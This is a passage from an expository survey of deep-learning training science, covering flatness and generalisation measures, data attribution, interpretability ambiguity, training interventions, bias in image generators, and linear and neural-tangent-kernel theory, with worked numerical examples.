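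Supporters of flatness can measure it in a way that rescaling does not affect, or limit the claim to solutions that training reaches. The second defence has some basis, because rescaling symmetries produce quantities that stay constant when gradient descent takes very small steps. For a neuron with weights a and b trained to reach ab = 3, the quantity is a² − b². If both weights start at 1, they end at √3, and if they start positive with a² − b² = 8, they end at a = 3 and b = 1. Ordinary starting weights therefore do not lead to the most extreme rescalings.

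#### Comparing thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested how well more than 40 measures track generalisation in practice. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks while varying hyperparameters such as depth, batch size and weight decay. For each measure, they checked how often, of two networks, the one with the higher value also had the larger gap between training and test performance. Some measures of sharpness did well, while several based on the size of the weights did badly.

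This is strong evidence against measures that rank networks in the wrong order, but weaker evidence that the properties the successful ones measure affect test error. For instance, changing the weight decay could lower both sharpness and test error even if neither affects the other. Jiang and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by comparing networks that differed in one hyperparameter at a time, but a single hyperparameter can still affect test error in several ways.

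In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) objected to this approach's reliance on averages. Suppose a measure ranks networks correctly for 19 kinds of change and always wrongly for a twentieth. Its average score is 95%, but anyone who makes the twentieth change will get the wrong answer. Dziugaite and colleagues judged each measure by its worst results and found none that was reliable across all the changes they tested.

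Flatness could have a real effect and still fail this demanding test, because a change in width might also alter another cause of generalisation enough to outweigh it. The re-analysis is therefore evidence against flatness as a complete explanation of generalisation, but it doesn't rule out a partial effect.

#### Measures that move when the error does not

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, tested the reverse failure, in which a measure changes a great deal while test error barely changes. They focused particularly on the path norm, which is computed by squaring every weight, feeding the altered network an input of all ones, adding up its outputs and taking the square root, with an adjustment for the number of examples. For a single ReLU neuron with positive weights this gives ab, which is 3 for all the rescaled versions, so Dinh and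 colleagues' objection does not apply.

The path norm is sensitive to the choice of optimizer and learning rate. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on pictures of clothing. With stochastic gradient descent plus momentum (a running average of past gradients) and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as they added training data. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and no longer fell steadily. When they lowered Adam's learning rate to 0.001, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude as they added data. The test error barely changed across these settings.

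Adding wrong labels makes a dataset harder to learn, so a good measure should respond to them consistently. With momentum and a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm fell as the share of wrong labels grew, but with a learning rate of 0.1 it rose. The conclusion about how the path norm responds to wrong labels therefore depends on which learning rate is tested.

To compare measures, Zhang and Louis took pairs of networks whose test errors differed by at most 1, 2 or 5 percentage points and calculated how far apart a measure C was within each pair:

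spread = median of |log C₁ − log C₂|

A spread of 0.69 means that the measure typically differs by a factor of two between networks that perform almost equally. The experiments used two datasets and three architectures, with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight seeds. The spread due to hyperparameters, found by subtracting the spread between runs that differed only in their seed, was large for path norms and for several measures based on distance from the initial weights. The number of parameters had a spread of zero, but only because it is the same for every network with a given architecture, so a measure can be stable and still be useless as an explanation.

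They also proved that some changes to the weights have no effect on what the network computes. If a network's output does not depend on the overall scale of its weights, a run with an exponentially increasing learning rate and adjusted weight decay can produce exactly the same function at every step as an ordinary run, while its weights grow. With one common choice of settings, the weights can become about 150 times larger after 10,000 steps. Any measure that depends on their size then changes greatly, although every prediction stays the same.

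Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should respond to the choice of optimiser, since different optimisers lead to different functions. They ask only that it not change when performance and predictions stay the same. Their alternative is a measure based on the probability that random weights would fit the training data. It tracked the difficulty of the datasets well, but it does not depend on the optimiser, so it cannot show whether gradient noise matters.

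#### Removing the noise

To test whether noise is necessary, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers without it in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images, and computed each gradient on the full dataset. With longer training, adjusted settings and an added penalty on large gradients, the networks roughly matched the test accuracy of ordinary stochastic training.

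Batch noise is therefore not necessary for good generalisation on this task. The noise may still be one way to achieve it, because the penalty was meant to imitate an effect that theorists attribute to the noise. The result is also weak evidence against flatness as an explanation, because a penalty on large gradients may steer training towards flatter regions.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, removed gradient descent as well. Their simplest procedure draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. This is practical only for very small training sets. If each random network had an independent 50% chance of classifying each example correctly, ten examples would take about a thousand attempts and thirty about a billion. On such small training sets, the guessed networks generalised about as well as networks trained by gradient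 descent.

This rules out the claim that good generalisation always depends on a special property of gradient descent. But it fits the flatness hypothesis quite well, because a flat region contains more weight settings that fit the data than a narrow one, so random guesses are more likely to land there. The experiment also cannot show whether gradient descent contributes something extra on large datasets, where guessing is impossible.

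#### Making solutions flatter on purpose

Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, intervened on flatness itself using sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the highest loss within a small distance ρ of the current weights instead of the loss at the weights themselves. The main test was grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, starts to get new ones right. Because of this delay, researchers can see which changes trigger generalisation.

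The networks were small transformers learning to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97 or 113. They trained on 30% of the possible pairs. None of the 20 runs without SAM or weight decay generalised, and neither did any of the 180 runs with SAM alone, which covered nine values of ρ. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% generalised. In one setting, the solutions from SAM alone at its smallest ρ, which failed to generalise, were about 80 times flatter than those from weight decay alone, with an average sharpness of 0.00067 compared with 0.0547.

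Adding SAM to weight decay reduced the number of passes through the data that the networks needed to generalise by up to a factor of four. Each SAM step needs a second gradient calculation, so the largest reduction in computation was closer to a factor of two. SAM also sped up learning on several image and language tasks, provided ρ was not too large.

Harwani explains the difference with a small ReLU network that has to output x₁x₂ for inputs of 1s and −1s. One solution gives every training example its own neuron and outputs zero for anything new. The other uses one neuron for each combination of x₁ and x₂ and works on every input. With ten inputs, 100 training examples and his scale parameter set to 1, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues is 12 for both solutions. But the sum of the squared weights is 9,200 for the memorising solution and 16 for the general one, so weight decay favours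 the general one.

The sharpness, or largest eigenvalue, fits the flatness hypothesis even less well. It is 0.12 for the memorising solution and at least 1 for the one that generalises, which is therefore more than eight times sharper.

These results rule out the claim that flatness is sufficient for generalisation, because a single flat network that only memorises would disprove it, whatever else SAM changes. Showing that flatness helps is harder, because SAM doesn't change flatness alone. Harwani cites analyses which found that SAM also affects the size of gradients and favours certain kinds of weights. SAM also doesn't reliably make solutions flatter. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) reports that weight decay, data augmentation (training on altered copies of examples) and SAM often lead to sharper minima, sometimes with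 better generalisation.

It is less settled whether flatness is necessary. Han and colleagues (2025) argued that it is, because penalising flat solutions delayed generalisation. Harwani disputes this because his weight-decay runs generalised at much sharper solutions than SAM alone found. Those solutions may still be flat in another relevant sense, though, and he argues that Han and colleagues' measure changes when a classifier merely becomes more confident. His finding about weight decay may not be general either, since he cites work in which another optimiser found general solutions with much larger weights. Flatness may only speed up generalisation that something else makes possible, which fits the evidence better than the original causal claim.

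### Which examples made the model do this?

Data attribution tries to identify the training examples responsible for a behaviour. Biderman and colleagues point out that this covers two questions, which researchers often confuse. The first is how an example changes the result on average across many training runs with reshuffled data. The second is how much each example contributed to the model produced by one actual run, with its initial weights and data order held fixed.

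Even in a network with one weight, an example's influence in a single run can differ from its average influence over all training orders. Suppose the network learns from ten examples, one step per example, with a loss of (w − y)² and a learning rate of 0.1. Each step replaces w with 0.8w + 0.2y. Raising the last example's y by 1 raises the final weight by 0.2. Raising the first example's y by 1 raises it by only 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or about 0.027, because each of the nine later steps shrinks the effect. In that run, the last example has over seven times as much influence as the first. Averaged over all possible orders, every example has the same influence, about 0.089.

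In larger networks, an example's effects can even cancel out across runs. Suppose an example makes a dangerous answer 10 percentage points more likely under half of the random seeds and 10 points less likely under the others. Its average effect is zero, even though it changes the answer's probability in every run. A company deciding which data to buy for future models needs the average, but explaining why a released model gave a particular answer requires the effect in that model's own run.

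Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) addressed the second question in *MAGIC*. Their method fixes the randomness of a training run and calculates how the final model's output would respond to a small change in the weight given to each training example, by differentiating through every training update. They tested the estimates by removing examples and retraining with the same random choices. The agreement was much closer than with earlier methods for large networks, whose estimates often correlated only weakly with the real effects.

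This is good evidence that the actual-run question can be answered usefully, at least for modest changes. The estimate is a linear extrapolation from the original run, so it should become less reliable as someone removes more data. It could also fail when a small early change sends training into a different valley, as in Kwok and colleagues' experiments. Because it describes one set of random choices, it cannot predict how the same example would affect a run with another seed.

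### Several explanations of one network

Attribution traces a behaviour to training data, while mechanistic interpretability traces it to a circuit, a part of the trained network that carries out some computation. Finding a convincing circuit would seem to establish what the network had learned only if no other circuit could pass the same tests.

Biderman and colleagues collect several reasons for caution. Tigges and colleagues found that the broad mechanisms in language models persisted across training and model size, while the particular neurons involved kept changing. Sparse autoencoders and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that affect an output, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Those explanations can't describe anything the network learned, and may instead reflect patterns in the input data or the expectations of the person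 looking.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network's behaviour and internal activity identify a single explanation. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could search systematically through possible explanations. Some researchers look for a circuit and then interpret it, while others start with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues found that both approaches can give several incompatible answers. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, one circuit had several valid interpretations, and different algorithms matched the same network.

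A network for "exclusive or" shows how this can happen. It has two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One hidden neuron computes max(0, A + B) and another max(0, A + B − 1). The output is the first neuron's value minus twice the second's, which is correct for all four combinations of A and B.

One interpretation is that the network does arithmetic, adding the inputs and subtracting 2 when there is a carry. Another is that it does logic. The first neuron represents "A or B" plus "A and B", the second represents "A and B", and the subtraction leaves "A or B, but not both". Both interpretations give each neuron the same value for every allowed input. They also imply the same results for interventions. For example, setting the second neuron to zero when both inputs are 1 gives an output of 2 under either interpretation.

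The choice of circuit can be just as ambiguous. Suppose a larger network contains two copies of this pair of neurons, each contributing half of the output, and the answer is "yes" when the total exceeds 0.25. Either copy alone gives the right answer for every input. A researcher looking for the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour could report either copy, even though the two share no neurons.

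Méloux and colleagues studied tiny networks, and large models might have fewer equally good explanations or many more. Prediction doesn't require a unique explanation, since either copy is enough to predict the answers. But removing only one copy wouldn't stop the behaviour, because the other would still produce it.

Biderman and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on inputs outside the data that suggested them. In the small network, setting A to 2 and B to 0 gives an output of 0. This fits the arithmetic interpretation, in which 2 minus a carry of 2 is 0, but contradicts the logical interpretation if any non-zero input counts as true. Setting A to 3 and B to 0 gives −1, which neither interpretation predicts.

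## Changing training and knowing the result in advance

A developer who has found the cause of some behaviour still needs to know, before changing it, how large the effect will be and what else will change. The developer also needs to know at what point in training the change works, and whether the result carries over to other models and larger scales. For the one-weight network, a formula gives the effect of any learning rate at any step, but nobody has such a formula for a language model.

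An intervention is a forecast if someone states its result in advance and can derive it from an account of training. It is a recipe if someone tried several changes and kept the one that worked best. Recipes can be valuable, but the change that was kept usually looks better than it is. Suppose a team tries 20 changes that have no effect, and the measured losses vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.01. On average, the best of the 20 will appear to lower the loss by about 0.019.

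### Suppressing a pattern of attention

In a transformer, attention heads determine which other words to draw information from when processing each word. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied heads in BERT that specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. These heads emerged abruptly during a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, and scores on a grammar test jumped soon afterwards.

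To find out whether the heads caused the jump, they added a term to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. They trained three models for each setting and compared them after 100,000 steps. The grammar test is to identify which of two similar sentences is acceptable, so guessing would score 50%.

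| Grammatical attention | Loss | Grammar test | Average on other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |

Suppressing the pattern made the model's grammar worse, which supports a causal link between the two. Comparing ordinary runs would not have revealed this link, because the strength of the pattern did not correlate with grammatical ability across random seeds. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for grammatical ability, but a model without it still scored well above chance. The penalty used to suppress the pattern also discouraged attention to the words that matter most for grammar, which could lower the score whether or not specialised heads are important.

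Promoting the pattern left the grammar score unchanged and made the model much worse at other tasks. Someone who knew only that grammatical attention helps might have expected more of it to improve the model.

Chen and colleagues expected brief suppression to help because earlier research suggested that a simple strategy learned early can crowd out better ones. However, they chose the duration of 3,000 steps empirically, by testing several durations and comparing the losses at 100,000 steps. The advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

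The effect also depended on when the penalty ended, in a way that would have been hard to guess. Under suppression, the loss fell abruptly at around 6,000 steps as the model learned an alternative strategy. Models did worst on every measure when the penalty ended during this transition. Ending it later did less damage, but the usual spike in grammatical attention never occurred.

Timing is also a problem for sensitive data. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that models absorb new text most readily 10% to 20% of the way through training, and other evidence that memorisation peaks at the end. A developer deciding when to introduce private documents would need a theory that combines these effects, but no such theory exists yet.

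### Holding parts of a circuit fixed

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies whatever followed it. If a text contains "the cat" and later "the", the head predicts "cat". The induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each item, which item came before it.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied how induction heads form in two-layer transformers. Each input contained two labelled images and a third to label, from the same class as one of the first two. The labels changed randomly between inputs, so the network had to copy the right one from the context. For a long time it guessed between the two labels, and then the loss suddenly dropped almost to zero.

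The two-weight network with loss (ab − 3)² shows how gradual learning can produce a sudden drop in loss. Both weights start at 0.01, and the learning rate is 0.01. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so both grow slowly at first. After 40 steps the loss has fallen only from 9 to about 8.94, and most of the drop comes between steps 60 and 100. If b is instead held at its final value, √3, from the start, the remaining error in a shrinks by 6% at every step, and the loss is about 0.06 after 40 steps.

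Singh and colleagues did the same to real circuits, using a technique they call clamping: they fixed chosen parts of the network's internal activity throughout training and let the rest learn. When they supplied a perfect version of the earlier head's attention, the sudden drop remained. When they supplied the whole matching operation, so that the network had to learn only copying, the curve became smooth. They concluded that the drop comes from three operations that the network learns together: marking each item with its predecessor, matching the query to an earlier item, and copying the label. Most earlier work had focused on the first two.

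This account also explains the effects of changing the data. Adding image classes slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, while adding labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the drop in the full network's loss, so the loss curve alone would not have shown which part was responsible. Singh and colleagues suggest testing data changes on isolated parts, which learn much faster than the full circuit.

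Clamping also showed that removing parts of a finished network can be misleading. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point because the other heads duplicated its work, yet that head alone could reach 98%. Networks with only one active head in the second layer still learned the task, but more slowly.

The results may not carry over to language models. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) points out that experiments like this one put the answer in the context for the model to copy, and that induction heads alone cannot explain how models learn from context in more practical tasks. A researcher also has to know what a part should compute before clamping it. The technique is therefore better suited to testing an explanation than to steering a large model whose circuits nobody has identified.

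### Choosing data by inverting measured responses

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, start from a desired change inside the network and calculate which training data should produce it. They first measure how the network's structure responds to small changes in the data:

dμ = χ dh

Here dh lists the changes in the weight given to each kind of training example, and dμ lists the resulting changes in measures of structure, such as how freely the weights of one attention head can vary before the loss rises. The matrix χ contains the measured responses. Inverting it gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a chosen dμ.

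Suppose that adding one unit of weight to one kind of text raises structure 1 by 2 and structure 2 by 1, while adding one unit to another kind raises only structure 2, by 1. To raise structure 1 by 0.1 without changing structure 2, a developer would add 0.05 to the weight of the first kind and subtract 0.05 from the weight of the second. The method can account for side effects if someone has measured them and the responses stay proportional to the change.

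Wang and Murfet first used it on the induction circuit in a language model with 3 million weights. They identified the tokens most closely linked to the circuit, multiplied their contribution to the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models for each setting. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. A weight of 4 made them form earlier, and often produced three heads instead of the usual one or two. The theory correctly predicted the direction of these effects, but not how many heads would form or when.

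Their second experiment was harder because it involved choosing between two rules. Small transformers learned to classify strings of brackets as correctly or incorrectly formed. The training data left out badly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "())(". A model could get every training example right by checking the nesting or just by counting. Testing it on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because the nesting rule correctly rejects them all and the counting rule accepts them all.

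Under singular learning theory, Bayesian learning favours the simpler of two solutions with equal loss by a factor of about n^Δλ, where n is the number of examples and Δλ is the difference in complexity. For 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, that factor is 100. Wang and Murfet hypothesise that ordinary training has a similar bias. They looked for examples that would make one solution more complex than the other, added more of them to the data, and trained 100 new models on each version of the dataset.

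| Training data | Average accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With more "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
| With more "almost equal" strings | 49.7% |

An almost nested string is correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". An almost equal string has two more of one bracket than the other. Both rules reject all of these strings, so the added examples did not directly favour either rule. Adding them still changed which rule the models learned, in the direction forecast.

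However, the reasoning behind the second change was wrong. The almost equal strings should have made the counting rule more complex, but they made both rules less complex and helped the nesting rule more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a theory of small responses. The forecast of the outcome was correct, so they found this error only because they also measured the complexity of both solutions.

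The method completely eliminated the nesting rule but not the counting rule. A safety team trying to eliminate a bad rule would need much more reliable control. It would also need examples of models that had learned each rule, because Wang and Murfet took their measurements from 30 already trained models.

### Keeping unwanted abilities out of a model

Developers can remove dangerous material from the data before pretraining. Biderman and colleagues describe this as more robust than later fixes. They cite O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered the pretraining data of openly released models and reported safeguards that resist tampering. The claim is plausible because further training can restore an ability the model has only learned to withhold, but must teach an ability it never acquired from scratch.

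Removing knowledge from a model after training tends to have side effects. In one study that Biderman and colleagues describe, more than half of the interventions that produced memorised text relied only on parts the model uses for language in general. Disrupting those parts would also damage the model's other abilities, which may be why attempts to remove knowledge often reduce a model's quality.

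Kazdan and colleagues found that stronger models treat a document and its translation as more alike. A filter that catches only English documents might therefore work on a small test model but let a larger one learn much of the same information from translations. To forecast a filter's effect, a developer would have to know how much a model can learn from what the filter misses.

Other methods leave the data unchanged but add something during training that induces the unwanted trait, then remove it when training ends. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to show the trait, and preventative steering adds a direction to the model's activations.

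A network with one weight illustrates the idea. Its output is w + s, where s is supplied from outside, and the target output in the bad training data is 1. If w starts at 0 and s is 0, training raises w to 1 and the trait remains. If s is 1, the output is already correct, so the gradient is zero and w stays at 0. Removing s after training then removes the trait. If s is only 0.6, training raises w to 0.4 and part of the trait survives. If the same weight also carries a useful skill, the network fails to learn that skill. In a language model, the size of the outside contribution and the overlap with useful skills are hard to know in advance, so the example is a reason to try these methods but doesn't provide an estimate of how well they will work.

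### How many women should the training images show?

Biderman and colleagues ask what share of the training images for a profession should show women if the share of women in an image generator's pictures of that profession is to match the share in official US employment figures. They report that the obvious choice, using the employment share itself, fails and that no known training method achieves the goal.

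*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compares images produced by the image generator Stable Diffusion with its training images for 62 occupations, and traces much of the difference in gender ratios to the training captions. Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones. In the training images, 40% of the engineers were women when the caption mentioned gender, compared with 10% when it did not. The test prompts never mentioned gender, so they resembled the captions in the second group.

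These figures imply that about half of the captions mentioned gender, because 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%. Take 100 such images, with 20 women among the 50 whose captions mention gender and 5 among the other 50. A designer who wants 40% of the generated engineers to be women could add 25 photographs of women in either of two ways:

| Caption on the 25 added photographs | Women in all training images | Women where captions omit gender |
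|---|---|---|
| "Female engineer" | 50 of 125, or 40% | 5 of 50, or 10% |
| "Engineer" | 50 of 125, or 40% | 30 of 75, or 40% |

The two datasets contain the same photographs and the same overall share of women. But if the generator reproduces the images whose captions resemble the prompt, the first dataset still yields 10% women and only the second yields 40%, so the overall share cannot determine the result.

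Matching captions more closely to prompts removed most of the apparent bias, but not all. Seshadri and colleagues measured how much further generated images were from an even gender split than training images were. Across all occupations and prompts, this gap averaged 12.6 percentage points. It fell to 8.7 when they used only captions that didn't mention gender, and to 4.4 when those captions also resembled the prompts. The gap still varied by prompt: it was 1.1 points for "a photo of the face of" a worker and 8.7 for "a portrait photo". A gender split in the training images that gives the intended result for one prompt may therefore not give it for another.

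The settings used to generate images matter as well. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps. A setting called guidance, w, strengthens the influence of the prompt by combining the model's estimate with the prompt, s(prompt), and its estimate without one, s(none):

(1 + w) × s(prompt) − w × s(none)

Suppose that women make up half of the images the model would produce without a prompt, and that its outputs follow this formula exactly. The odds of a woman in the output are then the odds in the training images that match the prompt, raised to the power 1 + w. If the target is 30% women and the matching images contain 30%, their odds are 3/7. At w = 1, the output odds are 9/49, so the output contains only 16% women. To reach the target, the matching images would need to contain about 40% women. At w = 3, matching images with 30% women would give an output with only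 3%, and reaching the target would require about 45%.

Real generators follow this calculation only roughly, but *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva et al., 2025) confirmed that stronger guidance increases bias. Without retraining, its models produced less bias than the training data at some settings and more at others. Changing only the number of steps in Stable Diffusion moved the share of lawyers who matched the stereotype, presumably men, between 94.9% and 98.7%, so the share who didn't match it varied about fourfold. As the number of steps grew, the image-quality score soon stopped improving, but the bias kept rising.

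The answer to the design problem therefore depends on the prompts and the generation settings. A designer has to fix these first and then choose the share of women among training images whose captions resemble the prompts. The effect of retraining on those images is still a hypothesis, because neither group retrained Stable Diffusion with a different share of women in its data. Seshadri and colleagues compared existing models with their data, and Roos and colleagues varied the generation settings. A developer could retrain the model with several shares and interpolate between the results, but the resulting recipe might fail for the next model.

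### Fixing behaviour after training

Fixing the generator's outputs is much easier. If 10% of the engineers in its outputs are women and the target is 30%, a developer can add "female" to 22% of the prompts. If every prompt with the added word produces a woman, about 30% of the engineers will be women (22% + 0.1 × 78%). The developer needs no theory of training and can adjust the percentage whenever the generation settings change. OpenAI did something similar with its image generator DALL-E 2, which mostly generated images of white men for prompts such as "CEO". According to Biderman and colleagues, the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts.

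They object that this leaves the underlying bias intact. The fix covers only the requests its developer anticipated, and someone who runs an open model can leave it out. Another of their examples is Google Photos, which labelled Black users as apes. Google eventually stopped the app from recognising primates altogether, and more than a decade after the error it still could not recognise gorillas. That fix made the result predictable by removing a useful ability.

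Later fixes are easiest to justify when the harm is easy to detect and a safeguard can cover every route to it. A developer can also test such a fix on the exact model people will use and, if it fails, try again the same day. Testing a change to pretraining usually means training smaller models and extrapolating, and Chen and colleagues' experiments show how much damage a well-motivated change can do at the wrong time.

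The reply is that some biases and abilities survive everything done later. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that bias from pretraining persists through fine-tuning, and the known ways around safety training suggest that dangerous abilities persist too. They want a science of training to supplement later safeguards, not replace them. The two approaches also overlap, since fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are themselves training and, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue, also work by changing the data. Like developers who change pretraining, those who rely on fine-tuning or reinforcement learning cannot yet calculate how the new data will affect the rest of the model's behaviour.

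## Simplifying assumptions about the network and the data

Nobody can solve the equations of training for a real network, so theorists replace the network or the data with something simpler. A good simplifying assumption should make a calculation possible, and someone should be able to check whether it roughly holds in a real network. The conclusion should still hold when the assumption is slightly false.

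A prediction can pass the last test even when a guarantee fails it. The formulas for the one-weight network assume that its loss is exactly (w − 3)². Suppose the true loss has a small extra term, 0.001(w − 3)⁴. The prediction is still close: starting from 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, the loss after ten steps is 0.101 instead of the predicted 0.104. But the guarantee that training converges from any starting weight is now false. If the weight starts more than about 67 away from 3, each step overshoots 3 by more than the one before, and the weight diverges.

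### Networks without nonlinear parts

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, with no nonlinear operation such as ReLU in between. The product of these matrices is a single matrix, so extra layers add no new functions, and the network can never learn "exclusive or". Its training is still nonlinear because the output depends on products of weights, as in f = abx. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, solved the training equations for a network with one hidden layer.

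They began with the matrix of correlations between inputs and correct outputs. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs and has a strength s. In data about living things, a strong mode might separate animals from plants and a weaker one might separate birds from fish. If u is the strength with which the network currently represents a mode, then

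τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ, the inverse of the learning rate, sets the unit of time. Growth is slow while u is small, fastest when u is half of s, and slow again near s. The time to reach half strength from a starting value u₀ is

t = (τ/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

From u₀ = 0.01, a mode with s = 4 takes (τ/8) ln 399, or about 0.75τ, and a mode with s = 1 takes (τ/2) ln 99, or about 2.30τ. The table shows how a smaller starting value increases the difference between the two times.

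| Starting value | Strong mode at half strength | Strong mode at 90% | Weak mode at 10% | Weak mode at half strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.75τ | 1.02τ | 1.20τ | 2.30τ |
| 0.0001 | 1.32τ | 1.60τ | 3.51τ | 4.61τ |

In the second row, the network has almost finished learning the strong mode long before it makes visible progress on the weak one. The loss falls, stays nearly level and then falls again. The two-weight network that started at a = b = 0.01 is a single mode with s = 3 and u₀ = 0.0001. At its learning rate, τ is 50 steps, so the formula predicts that the mode reaches half strength at about step 86, in the middle of the drop between steps 60 and 100.

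The solution assumes small steps and equal weights in the two layers for each mode. It also assumes an aligned initialisation, in which the starting matrices match the modes of the data, so that each mode grows independently. From ordinary random weights, the modes compete. Saxe and colleagues simulated this case and found some delay, but the formula remained a good approximation when the random weights were small. Alignment therefore makes the calculation possible, but the small starting values cause the stages. If u₀ were 0.5, the weak mode would start at half strength.

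The remaining assumption is that the inputs are whitened, meaning that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Without it, the order of learning can change. If an input has variance q and is uncorrelated with the others, its equation becomes τ du/dt = 2u(s − qu), and u settles at s/q. Suppose one input has variance 9 and a true coefficient of 1, and another has variance 1 and a true coefficient of 4. Their values of s are 9 and 4, so from u₀ = 0.01 the network reaches half strength on the smaller coefficient at 0.26τ and on the larger one at 0.75τ. The network still learns strong patterns first, but only if strength means covariance with the output. Anyone with the training data can measure the input variances to check whether they are equal.

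Saxe and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network, with the S-shaped function tanh in its hidden layer, on the same 32 input patterns. It learned the modes on a similar schedule, although they warn that this probably depends on the task. They also found that a linear network's learning time does not grow with its depth if the starting matrices are random but orthogonal, meaning that they preserve lengths and angles. With the right overall scale, such matrices also let gradients pass through deep nonlinear networks with little distortion.

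In self-supervised learning, a network learns from unlabelled data. A review, *Neural networks* (2023), reports that linear networks model the training dynamics of recent self-supervised methods well, including methods whose updates do not follow the gradient of any function.

### Linearising around the initial weights

Theorists can instead keep the network's nonlinear response to its input and simplify its dependence on the weights. If the weights θ stay close to their initial values θ₀, then

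f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) is a fixed list of features of x, one for each weight, and training only determines how much of each feature to add. The earlier argument about subliminal learning used the same approximation. A small step on an example x′ changes the output for x in proportion to the error on x′ and to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

This function, the neural tangent kernel K, measures how much training on one input affects the output for another. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that, as the hidden layers of a suitably scaled network become infinitely wide, K approaches a function that depends only on the depth, the type of nonlinearity and the scale of the initial weights. In this limit, K also stays constant over any finite training time.

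When K is constant and the loss is squared error, the error splits into components that shrink as e^(−λt), where λ is the component's eigenvalue under K. At t = 3, a component with λ = 1 has shrunk to 5% of its initial size, and one with λ = 0.1 to 74%. Jacot and colleagues suggest this as a reason to stop training early, because the slow components may be mostly noise.

Both this theory and the deep linear network predict that the network learns strong patterns first, but they predict differently shaped loss curves. With a constant K, every component of the error shrinks from the start, and the loss falls fastest at the beginning. At a small, steady learning rate, a long plateau followed by a sudden drop in training loss is therefore a sign that K has changed. Singh and colleagues saw such a drop when induction heads formed.

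The network of n pairs from the discussion of learning rates shows why K hardly changes in a wide network. Its output is (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ)/√n, and for an input of 1, K is the average of aⱼ² + bⱼ², which starts at about 2. If the output starts at 0 and training with small steps raises it to 3, K grows by a factor of √(1 + 9/n). Dividing the sum by n instead of √n, and multiplying the learning rate by n, makes the same average grow by a factor of √10 at every width.

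| Number of pairs | Growth when the output is divided by √n | Growth when the output is divided by n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 216% |
| 100 | 4.4% | 216% |
| 10,000 | 0.045% | 216% |

In the first case, a typical weight moves by about 15% of its initial size with 100 pairs and by about 1.5% with 10,000. This is the lazy training described earlier. Jacot and colleagues describe the same effect in hidden layers, where each neuron's activity changes less as the layer gets wider but the combined change remains large.

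The features stay fixed because a ReLU neuron whose weights barely move responds to almost the same inputs after training as it did at random initialisation. Networks in the lazy limit learn by combining these random features and never develop a neuron that detects something specific to the task.

### A proof that needs 10²⁸ neurons

Lazy training made some of the first convergence proofs possible. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) proves that if a ReLU network with one hidden layer is wide enough and is trained with squared error, its training loss falls exponentially to zero with high probability.

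The proof follows the network's errors on the n examples instead of its weights. A matrix H, which contains the tangent kernel's value for every pair of examples, determines how fast these errors shrink. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of H in an infinitely wide network at initialisation.

1. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ₀/2, the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t).
2. If the loss falls that fast, no neuron's weights can travel far, and the maximum distance shrinks as 1/√m.
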